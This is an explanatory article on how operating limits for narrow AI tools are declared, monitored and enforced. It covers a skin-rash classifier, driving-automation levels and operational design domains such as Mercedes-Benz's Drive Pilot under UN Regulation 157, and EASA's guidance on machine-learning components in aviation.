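# Operating Limits for Narrow AI Tools: How They Are Declared, Monitored and Enforced

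## What a statement of operating limits is

The operating envelope of an AI system is the set of conditions in which its maker says people may rely on it. A carmaker states that its driving system works on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed. The maker of a diagnostic program specifies which patients it is for. A chemist who builds a model to predict toxicity gives the range of molecules for which the model's predictions hold. Each trade has its own name for a statement of these limits and publishes it in its own place, such as a regulatory filing, a product label or a short document released with the model. Most of these statements cover narrow tools, which are systems that do one job.

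An accuracy figure has no definite meaning without the conditions under which it was measured. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure AI systems in use, treats those conditions as part of the claim. If an automated car has done well in certain weather, on certain roads and in certain traffic, its record covers only those conditions, and extending the conclusion to others requires more evidence.

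An accuracy figure can leave it unclear how well a tool will work on cases unlike those in its test. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier from 6,000 photographs of rashes on 4,815 adult patients at two South Korean emergency centres. The classifier sorts each photograph into one of three diagnoses: urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) or cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. It classified 96 of 100 photographs from a third hospital correctly, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 99 percent. All the patients were Korean, their skin types were not recorded, and the researchers kept only photographs that were in focus with the rash in the middle. All 100 test patients had one of the three diagnoses.

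### Bridges, aircraft and learned models

Engineers issued limits for structures long before anyone issued them for software. The US federal rules for bridges, in *§ 650.305 Definitions* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), distinguish a load rating from a load posting. A load rating is the analysis that establishes how much traffic weight a bridge can safely carry. An engineer works it out from the bridge's plans, supplemented by inspection measurements. A load posting is the roadside sign that gives drivers the maximum weight.

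The flight envelope of an aircraft is a more elaborate limit of the same kind. On paper it is a closed region on a chart, with airspeed along one axis and load factor up the other. The load factor is the aerodynamic force on the aircraft divided by its weight; it is about 1 in level flight and rises in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. Under the US rules for large aeroplanes, in the part of the code that runs on from eCFR's *§ 25.207 Stall warning*, the manufacturer must show adequate strength at every combination of speed and load factor on the boundary and inside it. The rules also fix how high the boundary must reach. The positive load factor may not be less than

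n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000),

where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, except that n must be at least 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. For any aeroplane of 50,000 pounds or more this comes to 2.5. The structure must bear that load without harmful permanent deformation. It must also bear one and a half times as much, a load factor of 3.75, for at least three seconds without failing.

No manufacturer tests every point in the region. The rules require enough points to find the greatest load on each part, and engineers can choose those points because they know from mechanics where the worst cases lie and how loads vary in between. But a manufacturer may substitute calculation for a test only on kinds of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable, so the calculation also has an operating envelope.

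A learned model has no design plans from which to calculate its limits. Its developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on the examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up applying or the conditions under which that rule holds, and often nobody could. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the operating domain well. Its example is a program that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Road traffic presents the same difficulty because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

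The space of inputs is also far larger. A flight envelope has two axes, though engineers must repeat the analysis for different weights and altitudes. The Korean classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. None of these numbers corresponds to anything a doctor would put in a statement of limits, such as the patient's age or the presence of a fourth disease. A classifier that is right about one photograph may also be wrong about the same rash in dimmer light, whereas a bridge that can carry thirty tonnes can carry twenty. Developers can measure a success rate on a sample of cases, but they have no agreed equivalent of the aircraft designer's safety factor of 1.5.

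### Declared, trained and competent

When people say that a model "works" for certain inputs, they may mean any of three sets. The declared region, or operating envelope, is the set of inputs that meet the conditions the maker has written down. The trained region is the set of inputs like those in the training data. The competence region is the set of inputs on which the model's error stays below a chosen tolerance, whether or not the maker has declared them.

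The maker decides the declared region and can change it by editing a sentence. The trained region depends on the data the developers managed to collect. The competence region is specific to each model, so two models trained on the same photographs will generally have different ones. Nobody can map it completely, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input, as Dario and colleagues point out.

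Suppose a hospital adopted the Korean classifier with the label "for adults with a rash". The declared region would then include contact dermatitis and drug reactions, which are outside the trained region because the researchers used photographs of only three conditions. Given a case of contact dermatitis, the classifier can only return urticaria, shingles or cellulitis. Lee and colleagues raise this danger themselves and advise against using the classifier as a stand-alone triage tool. A narrower label, "for adults with urticaria, shingles or cellulitis", would bring the declared region much closer to the trained one. The competence region would still not match, because the classifier got 14 photographs wrong out of 600 that the researchers had kept out of the training set, all from the same two hospitals. If anything, that count understates the classifier's errors, since the researchers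 used those 600 photographs to choose the final version of the model.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli's *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes similar distinctions for a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the declared region. A rare European sign lies inside it but has only a handful of training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the developers did include, because of how they tuned the training. The remedy in the first case is to keep the car out of China, in the second to collect more pictures of the rare sign, and in the third to train the model again.

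The conditions covered by a tool's training data don't always fall within its declared limits, although safety authorities recommend that developers write the conditions first and then gather data to represent them. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against a declared set of approach conditions, with ranges for the aircraft's distance from the runway, its path and its tilt. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64 percent, met the conditions, and the team discarded the rest before training.

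### Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data. The term comes from statistics, which treats the training examples as draws from one probability distribution and the unfamiliar input as a draw from another. Hodge and colleagues divide the causes into two types. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same (p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not). One of their examples is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. For the skin classifier, the change might be a different camera or darker skin. In a semantic shift, the answers themselves change, either because a new category appears, such as contact dermatitis for the skin classifier, or because new knowledge changes the definition of an existing one.

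Such shifts can reduce accuracy even between similar institutions. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on neural network design, reports a test in which a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna was applied without adjustment to images from Barcelona. Both sets came from dermoscopy, in which a doctor photographs the skin through a magnifying instrument. Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 65.2 percent, and the share of melanomas that the model caught fell from 45.2 to 18.6 percent. A change of equipment can have a similar effect. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a lesion classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, dropped from about 74 to 55 percent when the researchers applied it to smartphone photographs. The mix of diagnoses also changed in that test, so the camera's share of the drop is unknown.

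Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, though. A model may handle an input unlike its training data well, and it may fail on a familiar one. The Vienna model, for example, missed more than half the melanomas in its home data. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, for inputs outside the declared domain as well as those the model has not learned. In its narrower sense, the term refers only to the training data, not to whether the maker declared the condition or whether the model gets the answer right.

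### Four approaches and three tests

Makers of narrow tools state limits in roughly four ways. In driving and aviation, they describe the permitted conditions in advance, as an operational design domain (ODD), and build the system for those conditions. Chemists compute the limits of a (Q)SAR model, which predicts a chemical's properties or toxicity from its structure, from the model's training data. Users can then check whether a new chemical falls within the model's "applicability domain". In medicine, the maker of a device states its purpose and relies on a trained clinician to judge whether a patient fits it. Developers who release models for general use, and scientists who build protein structure predictors, publish the limits as information, for instance in a short document called a model card, and leave readers to act on them.

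How well any of these works depends on whether people can specify, monitor and enforce the limits. Aircraft are a useful standard because their limits meet all three conditions well. The flight envelope specifies the limits in quantities that the crew can read off instruments. As the aircraft slows toward its stalling speed, below which the wing can't produce enough lift, a warning must begin at least five knots or five percent above that speed, whichever is greater. For enforcement, eCFR's *§ 91.9 Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual.

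The skin classifier does much worse. Its natural limit (use it only on urticaria, shingles or cellulitis) is easy to write down but nearly useless to a nurse, who would have to make most of the diagnosis before knowing whether the tool applied. Lee and colleagues tried to monitor the limit through the probability that the classifier attaches to each answer. When they set aside every photograph with a top probability below 0.80, they removed six of the 100 photographs and caught two of the four errors. One of the remaining errors, a case of shingles labelled as urticaria, had a recorded probability of 1.00, and no threshold they tried would have caught it.

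Diagnoses that the model has no label for are even harder to catch. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that a detector built to find them scored 0.599, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other designs use more than the model's own confidence. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a competence measure for automated cars that combines how well the training data covered scenes like the present one with how complex the scene is.

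Enforcement is a separate problem because a person can know the limit and cross it anyway. After investigating crashes of partly automated cars, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that manufacturers build in a safeguard to prevent these systems from being used in conditions they were not designed for. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also lists a request for federal agencies to verify that manufacturers have done so.

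### Levels of driving automation

In cars, how the driving is divided between human and machine determines who has to notice a limit. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which SAE, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. *Levels of Automation*, from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the levels in plainer words.

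| Level | SAE's name | What the system does when engaged | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No sustained driving; at most warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does the whole driving task within its ODD | Takes over on request |
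| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does the whole driving task within limited service areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does the whole driving task on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so one car may operate at different levels on the same trip. They also describe the roles that the design assigns to people, whether or not people perform them. In SAE's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

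At Level 2 the human has to watch the road throughout and usually has to notice when conditions no longer suit the system. The NTSB considers people poor at this kind of monitoring, based on its own investigations and decades of research in other industries. At Level 3 much of the monitoring moves to the system, which has to recognise that it is nearing the edge of its ODD early enough to hand over. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a feature that issues a request to intervene when, for example, its required conditions no longer hold. The driver must stay available even without a request, because the system may not issue one after a mechanical failure. A Level 4 system has to handle the edge of its service area without relying on a human driver. A Level 5 system would have no such edge, since its declared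 domain would be, as Hodge and colleagues put it, the whole real world.

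## Describing the permitted conditions: operational design domains for road vehicles

Engineers of automated vehicles prefer to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is permitted to drive, before they build the system. The maker chooses the roads, speeds and weather, then builds the system for those conditions and tests it against them. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle simulation and testing, argues that the ODD has to come first because nobody can establish a system's true capabilities and limits without it. Users who don't know those limits may then misuse the system.

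Limits on road type, speed and temperature are appealing largely because the car can check them using maps and sensors. It can compare its surroundings with the list and keep automated driving off when they don't match. The driver of a Level 3 car doesn't need to know the list.

### What an ODD contains

SAE J3016, the taxonomy of automation levels, also supplies the usual definition of an ODD, which Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one of its features, was specifically designed. These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Each feature of the system has its own ODD, so one car may have several.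 An ODD is a declared region because it is defined by what the designers intended, and it may be smaller or larger than the competence region.

Two standards, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), turn the definition into a checklist with three headings. Scenery covers fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, lanes, junctions, tunnels and bridges, as well as temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke or dust, and the quality of radio and positioning signals. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own movement. A maker gives each attribute a permitted range or rules it out.

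*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that this checklist describes the operational domain, meaning the surroundings a vehicle may encounter, rather than the ODD. Heavy rain, for example, is part of the operational domain whether or not any car can drive in it. It becomes part of an ODD only when a maker sets a limit on it for a particular system. The paper also criticizes SAE's definition for not stating how the two are related, an omission it says has led other researchers to invent more terms with vague meanings.

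### A motorway ODD, line by line

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, provides an example of a finished ODD. It falls under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without further driver input. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. Its first version capped speed at 60 km/h. The cap is now 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

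German regulators approved Drive Pilot for 60 km/h in December 2021 (DW, *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*) and for 95 km/h three years later (Mercedes-Benz, *Approved*, 2024). Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) gives the fullest account of the system's limits, although the company wrote much of it in 2019, before the system went on sale. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, adds several conditions for the faster version. *Mercedes drive pilot speed germany level 3 autonomous* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) describes the lighting condition only as "optimal light".

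| Condition | UN Regulation 157 | Drive Pilot in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Road | No pedestrians or cyclists; a physical barrier between the two directions | Motorways on the car's high-definition map; right-hand lane only |
| Speed | At most 130 km/h | At most 95 km/h |
| Traffic | No fixed limit | Another vehicle ahead |
| Weather | Must "allow the operation" | Above 4 °C; no heavy rain, snowstorm or heavy fog |
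| Light | Must "allow the operation" | "Optimal light" |
| Road features | Must "allow the operation" | Readable lane markings; no roadworks; in the 2019 text, no tunnels or toll booths |
| Driver | In the seat, belted and able to take over | The same; the driver may watch a film but not sleep |

The regulation sets conditions for the road, the speed and the state of the driver. It leaves most of the rest to the manufacturer, who must declare the types of situation in which the car will hand back control. The manufacturer also partly determines the top speed, which it declares based on the sensors' forward range. Two cars with the same approval can therefore have quite different ODDs, and so can one system in two countries. In the United States, Drive Pilot ran only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to the trade publication WardsAuto. The California DMV licensed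 it for highways in five named parts of the state and the interstate to Nevada.

Some of the conditions are much easier to observe than others. A thermometer can check the 4 °C limit, which presumably stands in for the risk of ice. Location is harder to establish, so the car combines satellite positioning with a second method that compares the positions of signs, poles and guardrails with a map. "Heavy rain" has no numerical threshold. The car has a wetness sensor in the wheel arch and also monitors its cameras and other sensors for degraded performance. In practice, the car reaches its weather limit when it detects that its sensors no longer work well enough, which raises the problem of whether a system can detect its own failures.

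The driver does not see these checks. According to TÜV Rheinland, if the driver can activate the system at the steering wheel, all the conditions are met. If any condition is not met, the system will not activate, even if the driver keeps trying.

### At the boundary

A journey rarely ends inside the ODD. When the car nears the limit, United Nations rules prescribe what must happen:

1. **Detection.** The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control. Some are planned events, such as the driver's exit from the motorway, which it knows about from the start. Others are unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance.
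2. **Takeover request.** For a planned event the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops.
3. **Waiting.** The system goes on driving. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. After four seconds at the latest, the warning must become more urgent and include vibration.
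4. **Takeover.** The driver can take hold of the wheel, and the system switches off once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of the driver's gaze. Steering, or braking with a hand on the wheel, also ends automated driving.
5. **Minimal risk manoeuvre.** If the driver does nothing, the car brings itself to a halt with its hazard lights on. It may start this manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure makes it necessary at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

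These figures determine how far ahead a car must know about a planned limit. If it holds a speed of v metres per second for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels

d = 10v + v² / 8

metres before it stops. That is about 200 metres at 60 km/h, 350 at 95 and 525 at 130. Raising the speed cap thus requires earlier knowledge of the boundary as well as better sensors.

A car gets no such notice of a fog bank, and must keep driving for ten seconds or more outside its ODD. According to Brettin and colleagues, J3016 allows a system to operate briefly beyond its limits after a sudden change in the weather or the loss of lane lines. Drive Pilot can follow the lane from its map for a short time when the markings fade, and asks the driver to take over only if the loss continues. The declared limit therefore has to lie some way inside the conditions the car can handle, much as an aircraft's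 stall warning must begin several knots above the stalling speed. Unlike the aviation rule, the UN regulation gives no general figure for that margin.

The limits also apply to the driver. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it can't, it issues a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it asks the driver to take over. It also does so if the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

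Even a successful stop may leave the car in danger. Several of the researchers behind the 2026 teleoperation paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons a car might start a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to passenger interference. They find that regulations in Europe and the US barely cover how the stranded car should get moving again or leave the road.

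Brettin and colleagues propose drawing the boundary of an ODD around the places where a vehicle can still make an adequate emergency stop. In their example, a driverless car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to steer it through. If the connection then fails, the car is left without a driver in a place where it wasn't designed to stop safely. Under their proposal, the operator could take the car only where it could still make an adequate emergency stop.

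### The same limits at Level 2

Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, also have an ODD, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road both inside and outside it. Leaving the ODD may change how well the car steers, but it doesn't change the driver's role. With a Level 3 system, the driver may look away while the car is inside its ODD.

This difference lets a manufacturer offer a much wider ODD at Level 2. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that Mercedes-Benz's new motorway assistant will let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026. A second system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, will follow in the first half of 2027 and handle junctions, traffic lights and dense city traffic. Neither has Drive Pilot's cap of 95 km/h, but both require the driver to be ready to take over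 at any moment. Assist Pro also lacks the full backup systems that a Level 3 car needs in order to keep driving after a fault. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes-Benz would mainly have to add duplicate steering, braking and power systems to reach Level 3.

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that the company had temporarily scrapped the system. It plans a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. According to S&P Global (2026), customers were disappointed by a product that cost €6,000 to €7,000, was of limited use and regularly switched itself off. Mercedes-Benz also cited the difficulty of certifying Level 3 systems state by state in the US.

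The retreat shows that a carefully drawn ODD can be too narrow for the system to sell, and that a manufacturer can let drivers use a system on far more roads by returning responsibility to them. It doesn't show that the limits were wrong, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Drive Pilot was unsafe inside its ODD.

### How long the list must be

Drive Pilot's conditions fit into a short table. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that such a list leaves out much of what engineers have to consider. In traditional software, engineers can trace each requirement to a part of the design and a test. They can't do this when a model is trained on data, so they must at least make sure that the training and testing cover every relevant condition. The US road-safety regulator's 2017 guidance listed road types, geography, speed, weather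 and "other domain constraints". In the researchers' experience, much of the difficulty lies in the last item.

Their own list includes blue stop signs, lanes that reverse direction during a hurricane evacuation, funeral processions and smashed insects on a sensor. It has four dimensions: the operating conditions, the objects and events that a vehicle meets, the manoeuvres it makes and the faults it may develop. Engineers must consider combinations of all four, because a vehicle that copes with rain, a lane change and a dirty camera separately may fail when they coincide. The paper groups its entries under 8 headings for conditions, 17 for objects and events, 4 for manoeuvres and 21 for faults. Taking just one heading from each dimension gives

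8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424

combinations, and each heading contains many separate cases. For every combination, the maker must either show that the vehicle can handle it or place it outside the permitted operation. Calling it unlikely is not enough. A one-in-a-million event will happen about once a day to a fleet that makes a million trips a day.

Koopman and Fratrik concede that their list is "almost certainly incomplete", and that handling everything on it would still not prove a vehicle safe. They offer it as the start of a shared public list, so companies don't overlook hazards others already know about.

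Standards writers have more modest aims. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, lets each manufacturer define its own ODD but supplies a common vocabulary. It also asks for descriptions specific enough for customers, regulators and road operators. Neither aim requires a complete list of hazards, but a description that serves a road operator well may still be a poor guide to what engineers should test.

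Limiting the ODD is a better way to handle the number of items, because it lets a vehicle avoid many of them, as Koopman and Fratrik themselves observe. Drive Pilot, for example, keeps to motorways and so avoids oncoming traffic, junctions and most pedestrians. Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz described this strategy to Autonomous Vehicle International as beginning with a narrow domain and extending it step by step. The list becomes shorter but remains open-ended, because a deer can still run onto a motorway or a lorry can drop its load.

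### From permitted conditions to required behaviour

Even a complete ODD specifies where a system may drive but not what the system must demonstrate it can do there, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. For example, "motorways in rain at up to 105 km/h" describes a condition, but a test also needs a task, such as changing lanes in that rain, and a standard for doing it well.

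The three engineers, who work at the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, list 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for depots. They then combine each behaviour with the conditions in the ODD:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is a behaviour, and ω is one choice of road layout, traffic rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. The result, S, is a family of test scenarios. In the worked example, the behaviour is a lane change, and the conditions are a three-lane highway at night, in rain, on a slippery surface, with another vehicle cutting in and leaving 1.5 seconds before a collision. To pass the test, the vehicle must keep a larger gap than it would in good conditions (20 percent larger, as an illustration) and settle in the centre of its new lane within three seconds.

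The UN regulation already contains some requirements of this type. When a slower car cuts in at a steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, an automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows time to react. With a difference of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. For situations without a rule of their own, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

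Shinde and colleagues add a systematic way to produce such requirements for any ODD, although they call their list illustrative and report no tests of whether it makes vehicles safer. They also know of no published measure of how much of a behaviour list a set of tests covers, so a developer could run thousands of scenarios without knowing what remained untested. In all eight behaviours on their highway list, the system stays in continuous control. The list omits handing the car back to a driver, which a Level 3 system must attempt whenever it reaches the edge of its ODD.

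## Setting limits for the learned component: EASA guidance in aviation

An ODD for a car covers the vehicle or one of its driving features, but the part trained on data may be a single program inside it. European aviation guidance gives the trained part its own limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper describes what makers will probably have to show when they seek approval for a system that contains a trained model.

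EASA uses "operational design domain" (ODD) for the operating conditions of the machine-learning component and "operational domain" (OD) for those of the whole system. EASA's OD is therefore close to what a carmaker calls an ODD. The component, which EASA calls an "AI/ML constituent", consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

The learned component needs separate limits because its inputs differ from those of the system around it. A collision-avoidance system operates in particular airspace and weather, with particular radio equipment, but the neural network inside it may receive only a few numbers, such as the height difference between two aircraft and the seconds left before they meet. Existing aviation standards also call for engineers to work from written requirements, but a trained network's behaviour comes from data,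 so the limits have to cover the data as well.

### From the pilot's task to the data

Under the guidance, a maker first writes a concept of operations, which describes in plain terms who will use the system, for which tasks, and how people and machine divide the work. It includes scenarios in which the system has left the conditions it was designed for, to show the fallback. The OD then states the operating conditions formally. Engineers break the system into functions, mark the ones that machine learning will perform, and derive an ODD for each learned component.

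The component's ODD is the set of conditions under which the component must work as intended. The ODD must also provide, in EASA's words, "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data" (quoted in Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Giving only a range for each parameter is not enough for this, because an airspeed range of 0 to 600 knots would admit a data set in which almost every aircraft flies at 450 knots. A model's test score predicts its performance on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the test data, so EASA also wants the ODD to give each parameter's distribution.

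The main ODD objectives come from several parts of the Concept Paper. Werner and colleagues cover the earlier ones, and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) covers those on data and testing.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| CO-04 | Document the concept of operations, including the OD and the system's limitations |
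| CO-06 | Break the system into functions and allocate them down to the lowest level |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the OD |
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the training, validation and test data |
| DA-07 | Have subject experts check that the ODD's parameters are correct and complete |
| DM-07 | Show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs |
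| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Cover the combinations of ODD parameters in verification |

The steps that concern data and training are part of what EASA calls learning assurance, which covers everything a developer does to show, with enough confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected.

Once the component is in service, a monitor can compare incoming values with the ranges and distributions stated in the ODD, but only for parameters that the ODD lists. Some of those parameters are hard to observe. Weather, for example, affects the camera image the model receives but isn't supplied to the model as a number.

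### Where the rules stand

The Concept Paper isn't binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but can apply its contents to a particular certification project.

EASA published the first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026 (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025), but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report.

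Issue 2 of EASA's guidance covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under human oversight (Level 2). These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a Level 3 for operations in which the human may be remote or absent. The first issue of the accompanying industry standard is narrower. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025 applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two strictest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

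### An ODD as a region of data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) presents some of the thinking behind that standard. Developers of road vehicles tend to turn an ODD into scenarios, such as a lane change in rain with another car cutting in. Kaakai and colleagues instead treat it as a region in a space of measurable parameters and classify each data point by where it lies.

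The parameters fall into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, including the brightness or blur of a camera image. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working with worn parts or a failed sensor.

EASA's guidance gives the example of a flight envelope that plots altitude against Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. A learned component works during take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The model's operational design domain (ODD) is now smaller than the component's. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model,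 but for the component it is a "corner case", where both parameters are at the edge of their permitted range. The software around the model must therefore recognise such an input and handle it another way.

The same example shows how a specification can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers meant to include them, the ODD is missing a requirement, and they will discover this only in service, when the real range turns out to extend to Mach 0.5.

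Two of the categories cover data that only look normal. An "inlier" is a point that falls inside the ODD because of a data-handling error, such as an altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet. A "novelty" is within every stated range but belongs outside the ODD, which lacks the parameter needed to exclude it. Both are hard to find, and a novelty looks like any other point until someone thinks of the missing parameter.

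A scenario list has a different weakness, because it can include only conditions its writers thought of, such as the smashed insects on a sensor in Koopman and Fratrik's list. A data-centred ODD represents those insects as a degree of blur, so engineers have to anticipate the blur but not the insects that cause it. This approach suits functions whose inputs are a limited set of physical quantities, which are common in aviation and rare on city streets.

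### Deriving the two domains

EASA says what the OD and the ODD must achieve but doesn't prescribe how to write them. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) provide a method and try it on an experimental collision-avoidance system called PYCASX. Established designs for such systems look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are too large for current certified avionics to store easily. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables. One network advises the pilot on climbing or descending, and another on turning.

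The team writes the OD as a table, in a format adapted from the automotive standard ISO 34503. Each row includes or excludes a condition. The 37 rows for PYCASX include aeroplanes between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, require both aircraft to broadcast their positions, and exclude all adverse weather. The team then checks whether each condition is relevant to a given network. It leaves latitude out of the ODD for the climb-or-descend network, which gives the same advice at any latitude. It also leaves out absolute altitude, because the network uses the difference in height between the aircraft.

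That difference needs its own range, which follows from the OD. If each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, they can close at up to 10,000 feet a minute. The network covers up to the next 60 seconds, so the relevant difference is at most 10,000 feet in either direction. Engineers then add conditions that matter only at component level, such as errors in satellite positioning and the pilot's reaction time. The finished ODD has 16 attributes.

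An earlier research consortium, MLEAP, had used six to describe a similar component. Its list didn't include the type of aircraft, so data on helicopters could have entered the training set unnoticed.

Although the ODD is detailed, some of its entries are unrealistic. It sets the pilot's reaction time at zero seconds, following earlier research, and assumes no positioning error. If these values were applied literally, no human pilot could fly within the ODD. The format also can't express a range that depends on another parameter, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules, so it has to allow the widest range in all cases.

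By the team's count, the method meets eight of the eleven requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly meets the other three. One gap, which is central to the ODD, is that the column for distributions is empty except where a parameter has a single value, because the team could fill it in only after collecting the data. So although the method derives limits entirely from the system's purpose, the limits can't be completed without data.

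### Covering every combination

Once a component has an ODD, DM-08 requires "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". Suppose there are ten parameters and engineers cut the range of each into five bins. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each would take 113 days at one simulated test per second, and an eleventh such parameter would make it five times as long.

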